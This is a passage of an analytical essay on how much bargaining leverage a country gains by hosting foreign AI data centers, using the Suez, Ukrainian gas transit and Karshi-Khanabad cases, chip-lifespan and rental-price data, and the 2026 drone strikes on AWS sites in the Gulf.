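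Other trade adjusted more slowly. Feyrer's *Distance, Trade, and Income* (2009) compared trade between the same pairs of countries before, during and after the closure, which removes the effect of lasting ties such as a common language. He found that trade took about three years to adjust fully and ended up roughly 0.5% lower for each 1% of added sea distance. By that estimate, two countries whose sea route doubled in length would trade about 30% less. The average distance to trading partners, weighted by trade, grew by about 31% for India and Pakistan but by only 3.3% for Britain and 0.8% for the United States. A host that closed a canal to put pressure on a great power might therefore mostly hurt poorer countries nearby. Feyrer left out oil exporters, so his figures do not cover the tanker trade.

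Egypt lost canal dues that had come to $224.1 million in the year before the closure. In *An Examination of the International Flow of Crude Oil*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Connors (1969) predicted that the canal would never regain its old importance for crude oil, even if Egypt deepened it. Three years after the canal reopened, Maritime Reporter (1978) described a study that found a tanker's savings from using the canal depended on its size, the distance saved and current freight rates. Rates were low at the time because the world had far too many tankers, so the long way around was cheap.

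Traffic through the Suez Canal eventually recovered. About 26,000 vessels used it in 2023, compared with 21,250 in 1966. But attacks on shipping in the Red Sea made the route dangerous. Although the canal stayed open, the container tonnage passing through it had fallen by 82% by the first half of February 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Troubled waters*.

### Russia's pipelines around Ukraine

In the early 1990s more than 90% of Russian gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine, according to *Implications of the Russia-Ukraine gas transit deal for alternative pipeline routes* (Pirani, Sharples and colleagues, 2020). Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, spent the next three decades building other routes. Blue Stream, under the Black Sea to Turkey, opened in 2003 and can carry 16 billion cubic meters (bcm) a year. Yamal-Europe, through Belarus and Poland, reached its full capacity of 33 bcm a year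 in 2006. Nord Stream, under the Baltic to Germany, added 55 bcm from 2011, and TurkStream added 31.5 bcm from 2020.

Russian gas transit through Ukraine peaked at 141 billion cubic meters (bcm) in 1998, according to an article from the Kennan Institute, a research center on Russia and its neighbors. S&P Global puts it at 117 bcm in 2008 and 41.6 bcm in 2021. Russia's total exports to Europe grew over the same decades, so most of this decline came from gas moving to the new routes. The later decline had more to do with the war. ExPro's *Russian gas transit through Ukraine fell to a historic low* reports that volumes halved to about 20 bcm in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Transit ended on January 1, 2025, when the last contract ran out.

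Laying the pipe was the quick part of building a route around Ukraine. Ships laid TurkStream's two undersea lines in 15 months, and contractors finished 85% of a second Baltic pipeline, Nord Stream 2, in little more than a year. But Denmark took nearly three years to grant Nord Stream 2 a permit, and in December 2019 the threat of American sanctions made the pipe-laying company stop work. TurkStream gas also needed new pipelines across Bulgaria and Serbia before it could reach Hungary. Governments outside the bargain between Russia and Ukraine could therefore prolong Gazprom's dependence on Ukraine.

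Ukraine benefited from that delay. Its transit contract with Gazprom was due to expire at the end of 2019, and Nord Stream 2 was still unfinished. Under the old contract, Gazprom paid only for the gas it sent. The new one required it to pay for 65 bcm in 2020 and 40 bcm a year from 2021 to 2024, whether or not it used the capacity. In January 2020, Gazprom used less than half of the capacity it had paid for. Ukraine won this guarantee even though Russia had already built most of its alternative routes, because Russia still lacked Nord Stream 2.

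The guarantee later proved hard to enforce. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Ukraine's state gas company booked more than $1 billion a year in transit revenue under the contract, while Gazprom paid about $400 million. Gazprom got around the obligation by offering part of the gas at an entry point in territory Russia had seized, where Ukraine's pipeline operator had to refuse it.

In *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009) used game theory to calculate how much power each country got from the pipeline network. When they counted only existing pipes, Ukraine and Belarus looked strong because both could block the flow. When they included the pipes Russia could build, Russia clearly dominated. Using a related model, Hubert and Cobanli found that Nord Stream's strategic value was large enough to justify its high cost. South Stream, another planned route, would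 have added little, because a second good alternative improves a user's bargaining position much less than the first.

This is almost the reverse of the obsolescing bargain, in which power passes to the host after the investor has built. Gazprom kept investing, but in pipelines that bypassed Ukraine. A Ukrainian energy analyst writing for the Kennan Institute says that Ukraine never chose to stop the flow while a contract was in force, and that Russia suspended it twice. If so, Gazprom built the bypasses partly to escape a threat that Ukraine had not carried out, and partly to gain more influence over Ukraine.

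In 2021, Ukraine was using less than 30% of its gas pipeline network's capacity, according to Enerdata, although it could also import gas from Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. Russia's new routes also lost value after the invasion, as European buyers turned to other suppliers. By 2025, Gazprom was sending Europe only 18 bcm a year, all of it through TurkStream, according to The Moscow Times' *Gazprom's Gas Exports to Europe Fall to Lowest Level Since Early 1970s* (2025).

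### The eviction from Karshi-Khanabad

The United States began using Karshi-Khanabad, a Soviet-era airfield in southern Uzbekistan, in October 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. It paid no rent, and either government could end the agreement with 180 days' notice. In *Uzbekistan's Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad*, a report for Congress, Nichol (2006) writes that Uzbekistan sought better terms from late 2003 by submitting six draft leases, and the Americans rejected them all. In April 2005 American commanders decided they might need another base.

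The following month, Uzbek forces shot large numbers of civilians in the city of Andijan, and Washington backed calls for an investigation. Uzbekistan first restricted night flights and heavy cargo planes at the base. On July 28, refugees from Andijan flew to Romania on a flight the United States had helped arrange, and the next day Uzbekistan gave the Americans notice to leave the base.

By then the Air Force had moved its search-and-rescue aircraft to Bagram in Afghanistan and was sending its large cargo planes through Manas, an airport in Kyrgyzstan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kicked out of K2* (2010). Uzbekistan's earlier restrictions had served as a warning, and the Americans had used the time to prepare. American operations at Karshi-Khanabad ended on November 21, 115 days after the notice.

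The Defense Department, which had an obvious reason to play down the loss, said that the K2 closure had caused some logistical problems but had not markedly affected operations in Afghanistan. Marten (2005), in *Understanding the Impact of the K2 Closure*, agreed that other bases could take over most of the work, but not the transfer of Army supplies from aircraft to trucks. The trucks had carried those supplies into Afghanistan, including to places that were hard to reach in winter, and more of the supplies would now have to go by air.

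Marten also warned that the United States would have less bargaining power with its remaining hosts, and events in Kyrgyzstan bore this out. The rent for the Manas air base rose from $2 million a year to $17.4 million in 2006. In February 2009 Kyrgyzstan's president announced in Moscow that the base would close, while Russia promised his country more than $2 billion in investment and budget support. The American defense secretary, Robert Gates, called Manas important but "not irreplaceable". Four months later the two governments agreed on a rent of $60 million a year, thirty times the rent before 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (2009). The base operated until 2014.

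Uzbekistan did worse than Kyrgyzstan, which made its money from a threat that it withdrew in time. Uzbekistan received $23 million that the Pentagon owed for past services, but Congress canceled the money it had approved for runway repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Uzbekistan Terminates U.S. Base Agreement* quoted an analyst who had taken the eviction notice for a negotiating tactic and expected a deal. Marten argued that, whatever Uzbekistan intended, its president had lost a major bargaining chip because he could now turn only to Russia and China for security support.

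### What a host can take over

| | Suez Canal | Ukraine's gas pipelines | Karshi-Khanabad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service life | Since 1869, with an eight-year closure | Several decades of exports to Europe, until the end of 2024 | Four years as an American base, on an older airfield |
| Time to substitute | Ships could reroute at once; trade took about three years to adjust | Little more than a year to lay an undersea pipe; more than twenty years to replace most of the transit | 115 days from notice to the end of operations, with some work moved earlier |
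| Who operated it | Egypt's canal authority | Ukraine's pipeline operator | The American military, inside an Uzbek base |
| Could the host run it after taking it over? | Yes | Yes, but it needed someone else's gas | It could use the airfield, but not continue the American operation |

Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956 and ran it profitably, because ships can use a canal no matter who collects the tolls. A pipeline also keeps working under a new owner, but it is somewhat less useful to a host acting alone, since Ukraine could run the pumps but could not make Russia supply the gas.

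A base is worth most to the force that uses it. Uzbekistan owned the airfield at Karshi-Khanabad, and its fighter planes already shared it with American forces. When the Americans left, they took the aircraft, supplies and crews that had made the base important, and Uzbekistan gained only sole use of the runway.

A data center looks more like the base when it comes to seizure, since the host may get no usable machines. But a data center's host has one advantage, because aircraft can fly out during a notice period, while a data center operator has to dismantle racks of chips and get them through the host's customs. A host that seized chips it could run would gain more than Uzbekistan did.

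Interruption is another matter. Uzbekistan could not have flown the American supply missions, but it could ground them at night.

### How long the leverage lasted

None of these installations could move, but much of their traffic could go elsewhere. In the bargaining formula, S, the part of the loss that the user can avoid by switching, started small and grew, so these older hosts too had a limited period of strong leverage. S grew within months at Karshi-Khanabad, where other airfields already existed. It took longer at Suez, where shipowners needed more and larger ships, and longest in Ukraine, where Russia had to build the alternatives and get other countries' permission.

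Hosts kept some leverage even when the other side could leave. Kyrgyzstan raised the rent on the Manas air base although Washington said it could manage without it, and Ukraine won guaranteed payments although Russia had several other pipelines. Both made their demands while leaving would still have been inconvenient for the other side. An AI host might do the same with an operator that could move its work with some difficulty.

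The length of a host's window of leverage depends more on the user's spare capacity than on the site's immobility. Tanker rates nearly quadrupled in 1967 because there were too few ships for the longer route, while container lines had enough spare ships to abandon Suez within weeks in 2024. An AI operator with idle chips elsewhere is in a similar position, but one without them has to wait for a new site. The relevant delay is then the time to power, from a project's approval to its first running chips.

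Leaving one host may also strengthen the next one's bargaining position. The United States escaped Uzbekistan's demands for rent but then paid Kyrgyzstan far more than before, partly because it had fewer alternatives. If only a few countries can offer a large powered site, an operator that leaves one could face higher demands from the others.

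## How long the chips and the site keep their value

Ships still use the Suez Canal more than 150 years after it opened. AI chips age much faster, though published estimates of how long one lasts range from one year to nine. The estimates differ partly because people measure four different things: how long a chip works before it breaks, how long its owner takes to depreciate it in the accounts, how long developers use it to train the most advanced models, and how long it earns more than it costs to run.

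A host considering capture would care about how soon the chips break down, because it would have to keep them working itself. If it threatened interruption instead, its leverage would depend mainly on how much the chips still earn. The chips' accounting life gets the most press attention but matters least here, because a stopped data center loses the same cash however its owner depreciates the chips.

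### How often chips break

The shortest estimate of how long the chips last, one to three years, comes from a 2024 post by an investor who quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tom's Hardware reported the quote but could not verify the speaker's identity. A second figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, has a better source, but many people have misread it.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, including 148 times because of faulty chips and 72 times because of the memory attached to them. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% at an annual rate. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that extended the rate to 27% over three years. However, Meta was counting interruptions, not chips that had to be discarded. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli,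 2026) explains that most memory errors go away once the chip switches to spare memory and the job restarts.

Zeoli's data on actual replacements come from Delta, an academic cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The records cover 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, over 895 days, and 608 H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced six cards in all, or 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Those rates imply four A100s and two H100s, so one more broken H100 would have raised the H100 rate by half. A far larger sample from Oak Ridge National Laboratory also suggests that chips are durable. The lab ran 27,756 V100s, an even older design, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

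Cloud companies also keep chips for a long time. Microsoft retired its V100s after eight years and Google its last P100s after nine, and Zeoli says that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites Amazon's cloud chief, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Cloud companies benefit when old chips look durable, but customers can still rent A100s, and their availability would be hard to fake.

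Chip failures would therefore do little to stop a host from capturing a center. At Delta's rate, 100,000 seized H100s would need about 820 replacements a year. Keeping them running together would be harder, because a single failed machine can halt a training run spread over thousands, and Meta's job stopped almost eight times a day. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* that nobody could reliably predict when a major failure would occur in the production cluster they studied. A host would need spare machines and good engineers on duty at all times, even if the operator had not locked it out.

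### Accounting lives and Michael Burry's charge

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation. If the company assumes the chip will last longer, it deducts less each year and reports a higher profit.

theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, found that the three biggest cloud companies had moved to roughly six years by 2023. Two of them have since diverged or were never very clear, and Meta uses a figure of its own:

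| Company | Assumed life |
|---|---|
| Google | Six years |
| Microsoft | A range of two to six years |
| Amazon | Five years for servers, down from six |
| Meta | Five and a half years, up from five |

*GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned research page, dates Amazon's cut to January 2025 and gives faster progress in AI as the company's reason. Meta lengthened its own useful-life estimate at the same time, reducing its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Both companies were buying huge quantities of AI hardware, so their opposite decisions suggest that these estimates depend heavily on judgment.

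Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the useful lives companies assign to their chips are all too long. In November 2025 he argued that companies should not stretch the lives of chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also thinks the hardware goes out of date quickly (Tully, 2026).

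In response to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), which doubted the chip lifespans that companies assume in their accounts, an Nvidia spokesperson said that owners redeploy older chips for less demanding work through a secondary market. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes how an A100 might be reused. Its owner trains models on it from 2021, moves it in 2024 to inference for customers who pay for quick answers, and from 2026 uses it for cheap bulk inference. On that account, the chip has a useful life of six to seven years. Google says that some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, are running at full utilization after seven or eight years.

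Burry's figure of two to three years is how soon a better chip arrives, and an old chip can keep earning money long after that. But the companies' best evidence comes from chips they bought before the spending surge, when there were far fewer chips. Nobody knows yet what the millions of chips sold in 2024 and 2025 will be worth when they are six years old.

Lenders are more cautious than the accountants. Zeoli reports that borrowers repay loans secured on AI chips over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. During that time a stoppage could leave an operator unable to pay its lender, so a host's threat to cause one would be more effective than after the loan is repaid.

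### Use in frontier training

The research group Epoch AI measured how long chips are used to train frontier models, which it defined as models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It matched 149 such models to 14 chip designs. For each design, it counted the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

Epoch left out any chip design that developers had used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because they might use it again. It chose seven months because, among newer chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design had been shorter than that. The five remaining designs from the V100 onward had a median of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they come from a time when developers used many kinds of chip and trained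 only about two frontier models on each.

Five designs are a small sample. Developers announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use might have the opposite effect, by removing some of the longest-lived ones. Epoch also did not know what hardware nine frontier models used, and could not rule out that they would change the result.

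A host has less than 3.9 years in practice, because Epoch counts from when the chip goes on sale. If an operator installs a chip 18 months after its release, the median leaves 2.4 years of frontier use. A host hoping to exploit a race between AI developers would have to act within that time. Afterwards the center would probably be running models for users, so a stoppage would cost the operator revenue but would not delay its next big model.

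### What an old chip still earns

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli reports that the price on the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment, fell to $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025, and that one-year contracts, which are cheaper, reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025.

Prices then rose 38% in five months, and by March 2026 a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, even though the chip was more than three years old. On-demand capacity had sold out, and the cloud company CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s too. The spot price was $2.75 on September 14, 2026. Spot and contract prices are not directly comparable, but Zeoli was still using $2.35 as the going contract rate that month.

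So scarcity can extend how long a chip earns money. Stopping an H100 in March 2026 would have cost its owner more than stopping it the previous October. Further scarcity seems plausible, because Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If supply caught up, prices could fall as quickly as they did in 2024, and a host's threat would weaken too.

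The A100 has already been through most of this cycle. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running it costs only about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest is mainly data center space. The Tom's Hardware article *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts running into 2029.

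A chip still earns most of its money early. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If rental prices hold at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years. Half of the six-year total of $101,000 arrives in the first two years. If a host waits until the fifth year to make its threat, a stoppage would cost the owner only a little over a third of what it would have cost in the first year.

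However, few large fleets of chips will age all at once. In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes spacing out the company's purchases so that its chips don't become obsolete together. A country hosting a data center stocked this way would usually have some new chips to threaten, but the chips would never all be new.

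### What a powered site is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of a delay using a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center. They placed the same center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. For each, they estimated construction and equipment costs, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over a twelve-year life. Because IT equipment takes up about 80% of the capital, speed matters far more than cheap land or labor.

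They estimate that getting power takes about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The figures leave out early land permits and planning, and the Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land to open a smaller center in Mumbai.

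In the United States, each year of delay costs the model center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A three-month delay costs $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity for the whole twelve years costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. An operator should therefore prefer paying twice as much for power to waiting a year for another site. A host that controls the electricity price could raise it considerably before leaving became cheaper for the operator.

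These figures are estimates, and much of the relevant data is private, according to the study. They also apply to a center that starts late. An operator usually takes delivery of its chips near the end of construction, so a delay early in the project postpones revenue but does not leave much expensive hardware idle. When a host stops a running center, however, the operator has already paid for the chips, and they keep aging while unused. A year's stoppage would cost much more than $550 million if the operator could not use other machines.

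A host country's leverage depends on how long the operator would have to wait for a site in the best alternative location, unless customers or privacy laws require the computing to stay in the country. A new site takes 42 months in Germany, but an operator that can build in Texas would wait only 24, so Germany does not gain leverage just by being slow. Two years is still a long wait for AI chips, just over half their median period of frontier use.

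Operators can shorten the wait by generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines next to the data center. In the United States this can save a year or more. But the turbine maker GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028, and on-site power usually costs more than grid power. On-site power also gives an operator abroad some protection against a hostile grid company, although the host country may still control the gas supply and the permit to burn it.

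### Several generations of chips in one building

New Street Research, an investment firm cited in the Carnegie study, says that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. A building that lasts twelve years would go through two to four sets. The host could bargain again at each of the one to three replacements, provided that the home state allows the new chips to be exported.

The grid connection probably keeps its value longest. A substation that can deliver 100 megawatts to this year's chips can deliver the same power to the next generation, whoever makes them. It is also slow to replace, since large transformers in North America now take more than two years on average to arrive, and up to five.

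A power shortage keeps rents for old chips up, because customers cannot easily find powered space for newer ones. But it also gives an operator with a full site a reason to replace chips that still make money. *GPU Useful Life* estimates that each new Nvidia generation does three to four times as much work per watt as the last. On that rough estimate, the real cost of keeping an A100 running is far more than its $0.05 an hour of electricity, because a newer chip could use the same power to earn several times as much. Goedecke gives the example of Oak Ridge, which replaced its Titan supercomputer with a newer one, Summit, while Titan's chips still worked.

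The inside of a data center becomes outdated faster than its connection to the grid. According to *What Is The Lifespan Of A Data Center?* (Fadilpasic, 2026), a data center can keep running for a surprisingly long time but may stop being useful well before it closes. One reason is that manufacturers now pack many more chips into each rack, the metal cabinet that holds the servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in a single rack. The rack gives off too much heat for ordinary air cooling, so the building needs pipes to carry liquid to the chips.

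Suppose an operator designed a 100-megawatt hall for 2,500 racks drawing 40 kilowatts each. If the next generation draws 120 kilowatts per rack, the same power supply can feed only 833 racks. Two-thirds of the floor would be empty, and the rest would need heavier cables, stronger floors and a new cooling system. The site would still have its scarce 100 megawatts, but the operator would have to rebuild much of what lies between the substation and the chips.

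Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* partly supports this, warning that months of continuous training push hardware beyond what conventional data center equipment can take, and that operators now have to manage whole groups of connected machines together. There is little public evidence on how often a new generation of chips forces a rebuild. The cost of a rebuild is roughly capped, because construction, power and cooling together made up only about a fifth of the original capital cost, but the months of revenue lost during the work could matter more.

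A host has less leverage when its building needs a major refit, because an operator that has to spend a year rebuilding may also consider a new site elsewhere. The host can help protect its leverage by insisting from the start on a building that can take liquid cooling and denser racks.

Operators also have to remove old chips when they replace them. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of Re-Teck, which handles used electronics, argues that operators should have a resale plan before they install chips. Her company stands to gain from that advice, but planning for resale matters more in a foreign country, where used chips that still have some value must also clear customs.

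### A fixed site's share of world compute

A data center becomes less important as others buy more chips, even if its own chips never break. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100.

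That is growth in sales, but a site's share depends on the total stock. If sales grow by the same factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too, because recent purchases make up most of it. The two growth rates are already close. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that it grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, a site that begins with share s and adds no chips has a share of s/gᵗ after t years.

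For a site that begins with 1% of the world's compute, the formula gives these shares:

| Yearly growth in world capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (an invented slowdown) | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| 2.5 times (Epoch's rate for chip sales) | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 4.6 times (Li's rate for running AI agents) | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

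The last row grows faster because newer chips are better at running AI agents than their raw speed suggests. Li measures capacity by how much of that work chips can do, and by this measure an old site falls behind within months. The bottom two rates are unlikely to continue for decades, but even under the hypothetical slowdown, the site loses four-fifths of its share in four years.

Dilution is most damaging to a host that hopes to influence the whole market. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The two million H100-equivalents that Leicht thought the Emirates might reach would have been 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5 times in 2026, to 50 million, two million will be only 4% of it,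 which is below his threshold for an "AI oil state".

The prestige of hosting the largest data center also fades quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, in Tennessee, held the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and by June 2025 the record was 300,000.

Dilution weakens a host's bargaining power less when the host is dealing with a single operator. However many chips other people own, the operator cannot use them to replace its stopped chips if they are all busy.

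Replacing the chips slows the decline in a site's share of world computing capacity but doesn't stop it. A rough estimate is that each two-year generation of chips does three to four times as much work per watt as the last. At that rate, a site that replaced all its chips twice in four years would do nine to sixteen times as much work with the same power. Over those four years, world capacity growing 2.5 times a year would increase 39-fold. The site would keep about a quarter to two-fifths of its original share, and to keep all of it the host would have to supply 2.4 to 4.3 times as much electricity.

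## Whether the work can be moved when a host interferes

If a host cuts the power to a data center, the operator can respond by moving the work or by moving the machines. Moving the work means running the same programs on chips in another country and leaving the stopped chips where they are. Moving the machines means unplugging them, shipping them and finding another building with enough electricity. Claims that AI computing is mobile, such as Heim's point that users can reach chips from anywhere, usually refer to moving the work. In the bargaining formula, any work that can be moved adds to S, the part of the loss the operator avoids.

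### Moving a training run

During training, the operator regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a set of files from which the run can continue after a failure. It holds the model's weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them. To resume the run in another country, the operator needs a recent checkpoint, a copy of the training data and a cluster of similar size and design.

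Copying the files is quick. A common training method stores about 14 bytes for each weight in the model, two for a working copy and twelve for a more exact copy and two running averages. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would therefore take up 14 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 19 minutes, or about three hours if other traffic left only a tenth of the link free. A training text of 20 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is 80 terabytes and would take just under two hours on the full link. Collections of images and video can be much larger, and ten petabytes would take more than nine days, but the operator can copy the data before the run starts.

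The checkpoint keeps changing, so the operator has to get a recent copy out of the country before the host acts. Sending 14 terabytes abroad every hour would use 31 gigabits per second, about a third of the link's capacity. The operator would then lose an hour or two of training in a sudden stoppage. Operators are used to such setbacks, as Meta's Llama 3 run showed. Even if the host cut the data cables along with the power, the previous hour's copy would already be abroad.

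The operator will have much more trouble finding a free cluster. The chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so they need a very fast network between them, and idle chips scattered over a dozen countries are a poor substitute for a single cluster. If a run has 60 days left on 50,000 chips, it would need about 120 days on 25,000 similar ones, and the model would come out two months late. If the new chips came from another manufacturer, engineers would also have to adapt and retest the software. The operator could instead free a full-sized cluster by pausing another project, but that project would then be late.

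### Moving inference

A running copy of a model needs far fewer chips than a training run, often no more than one rack, so an operator can place copies wherever it has spare capacity. If copies already run in several regions, the operator only has to redirect users' requests, which can take minutes.

This difference in size helps explain why Brookings and AGSI disagree about which kind of work is tied to a location. Training can run almost anywhere that has a single large block of unused chips. Inference can run on small amounts of spare capacity, but its location matters more.

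Distance is a fairly weak limit on where the work can be moved. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through glass fiber, so serving a user from 5,000 kilometers away adds at least 50 milliseconds to each round trip. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would not notice the delay, but a program that sends the model 200 requests, waiting for each answer before sending the next, would take at least ten seconds longer.

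Cloud companies plan for failures mostly by shifting work between nearby sites. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into 39 regions. Each region has at least three zones, which are separate sites within 100 kilometers of one another that can take over each other's work. This protects customers from a fire at one site, but not from a government whose authority covers every site in the region.

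Some customers cannot easily leave a region. *Data-residency* laws require certain organizations, such as banks and public agencies, to keep their data inside the country. Other customers have never kept a copy of their data anywhere else.

### How full the clouds were in late 2026

Moved work needs free chips elsewhere, and in late 2026 the big cloud companies had few to offer. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in October that customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had grown 48% in a year. Hood also said that some computing capacity Microsoft had ordered from other companies would arrive late.

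Customers had also reserved capacity far ahead. Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier. That equals more than two and a half years of the company's cloud revenue at the current $63.9 billion a quarter. The total includes office software, so it is only a rough guide to how long contracts for AI chips run. But CoreWeave's A100 contracts into 2029 suggest that customers commit to AI chips for years. An operator that lost a site would therefore find that other customers had already booked much of the replacement capacity for years ahead.

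However, a cloud company can rent out all its chips without keeping them all busy, because customers reserve enough machines for their busiest hours and leave some idle at other times. An operator facing interference from a host could try to rent back some of this idle capacity at a high price, but no large cloud company publishes how much of its AI capacity is idle.

To see how much the size of the lost site matters, suppose an operator runs 10 gigawatts of data centers around the world and keeps 5% of its capacity idle at every site.

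| What stops | Capacity lost | Work interrupted | Idle capacity elsewhere | Work left without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small site | 100 MW | 95 MW | 495 MW | None |
| One medium site | 400 MW | 380 MW | 480 MW | None |
| One gigawatt campus | 1,000 MW | 950 MW | 450 MW | 500 MW |
| Medium sites in two countries | 800 MW | 760 MW | 460 MW | 300 MW |
| Medium sites in three countries | 1,200 MW | 1,140 MW | 440 MW | 700 MW |

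The operator can immediately move the work of a small or medium site elsewhere, so a host with only one such site would have little leverage. If the operator lost the gigawatt campus, more than half of that campus's work would have no machines to run on. If the operator was adding 2 gigawatts a year, its new sites could fill the gap in three months, but only by using chips it had already promised to someone else.

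The operator could also choose which work to drop. It might pause internal experiments or limit free users to keep its highest-paying customers running. It would then lose its least valuable 500 megawatts of work, which might be worth far less than the stopped campus had been earning. Long contracts limit this choice, because the operator may owe compensation to any paying customer it cuts off.

Two hosts with medium sites could together have leverage that neither has alone, but only if they bargained as one. If the operator made a deal with one of them, it could use its idle capacity to cover the other's site, and the second host would get nothing. With three hosts, the operator would still be 300 megawatts short after a deal with one. Each host would also be tempted to stay out of the dispute and sell its spare power and space to the operator at a good price.

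### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, objects hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the main power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. This was an ordinary safety measure, but it meant that local officials had stopped the whole center with a single order.

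The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment.

In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, a post for the research firm TeleGeography, Christian (2026) reports that two of the three Emirati zones failed together. Customers who relied on a second zone for backup could therefore lose both copies. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) reports that AWS services failed or worked badly, including rented servers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage them.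 Some customers would have needed that console to move their work.

AWS first estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connections, but the damage turned out to be much worse, and more attacks followed. By March 24 a second Bahrain zone was failing, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log by the networking company Alkira. On April 30 AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Repairs in the Emirates would take several months, and AWS had stopped billing customers there, according to a notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

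Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that in July, after Iran claimed to have fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain, satellite images showed damage to two of them. In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) says that the damage in Bahrain went beyond what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to survive. Some of that damage may have come from attacks after the March strikes.

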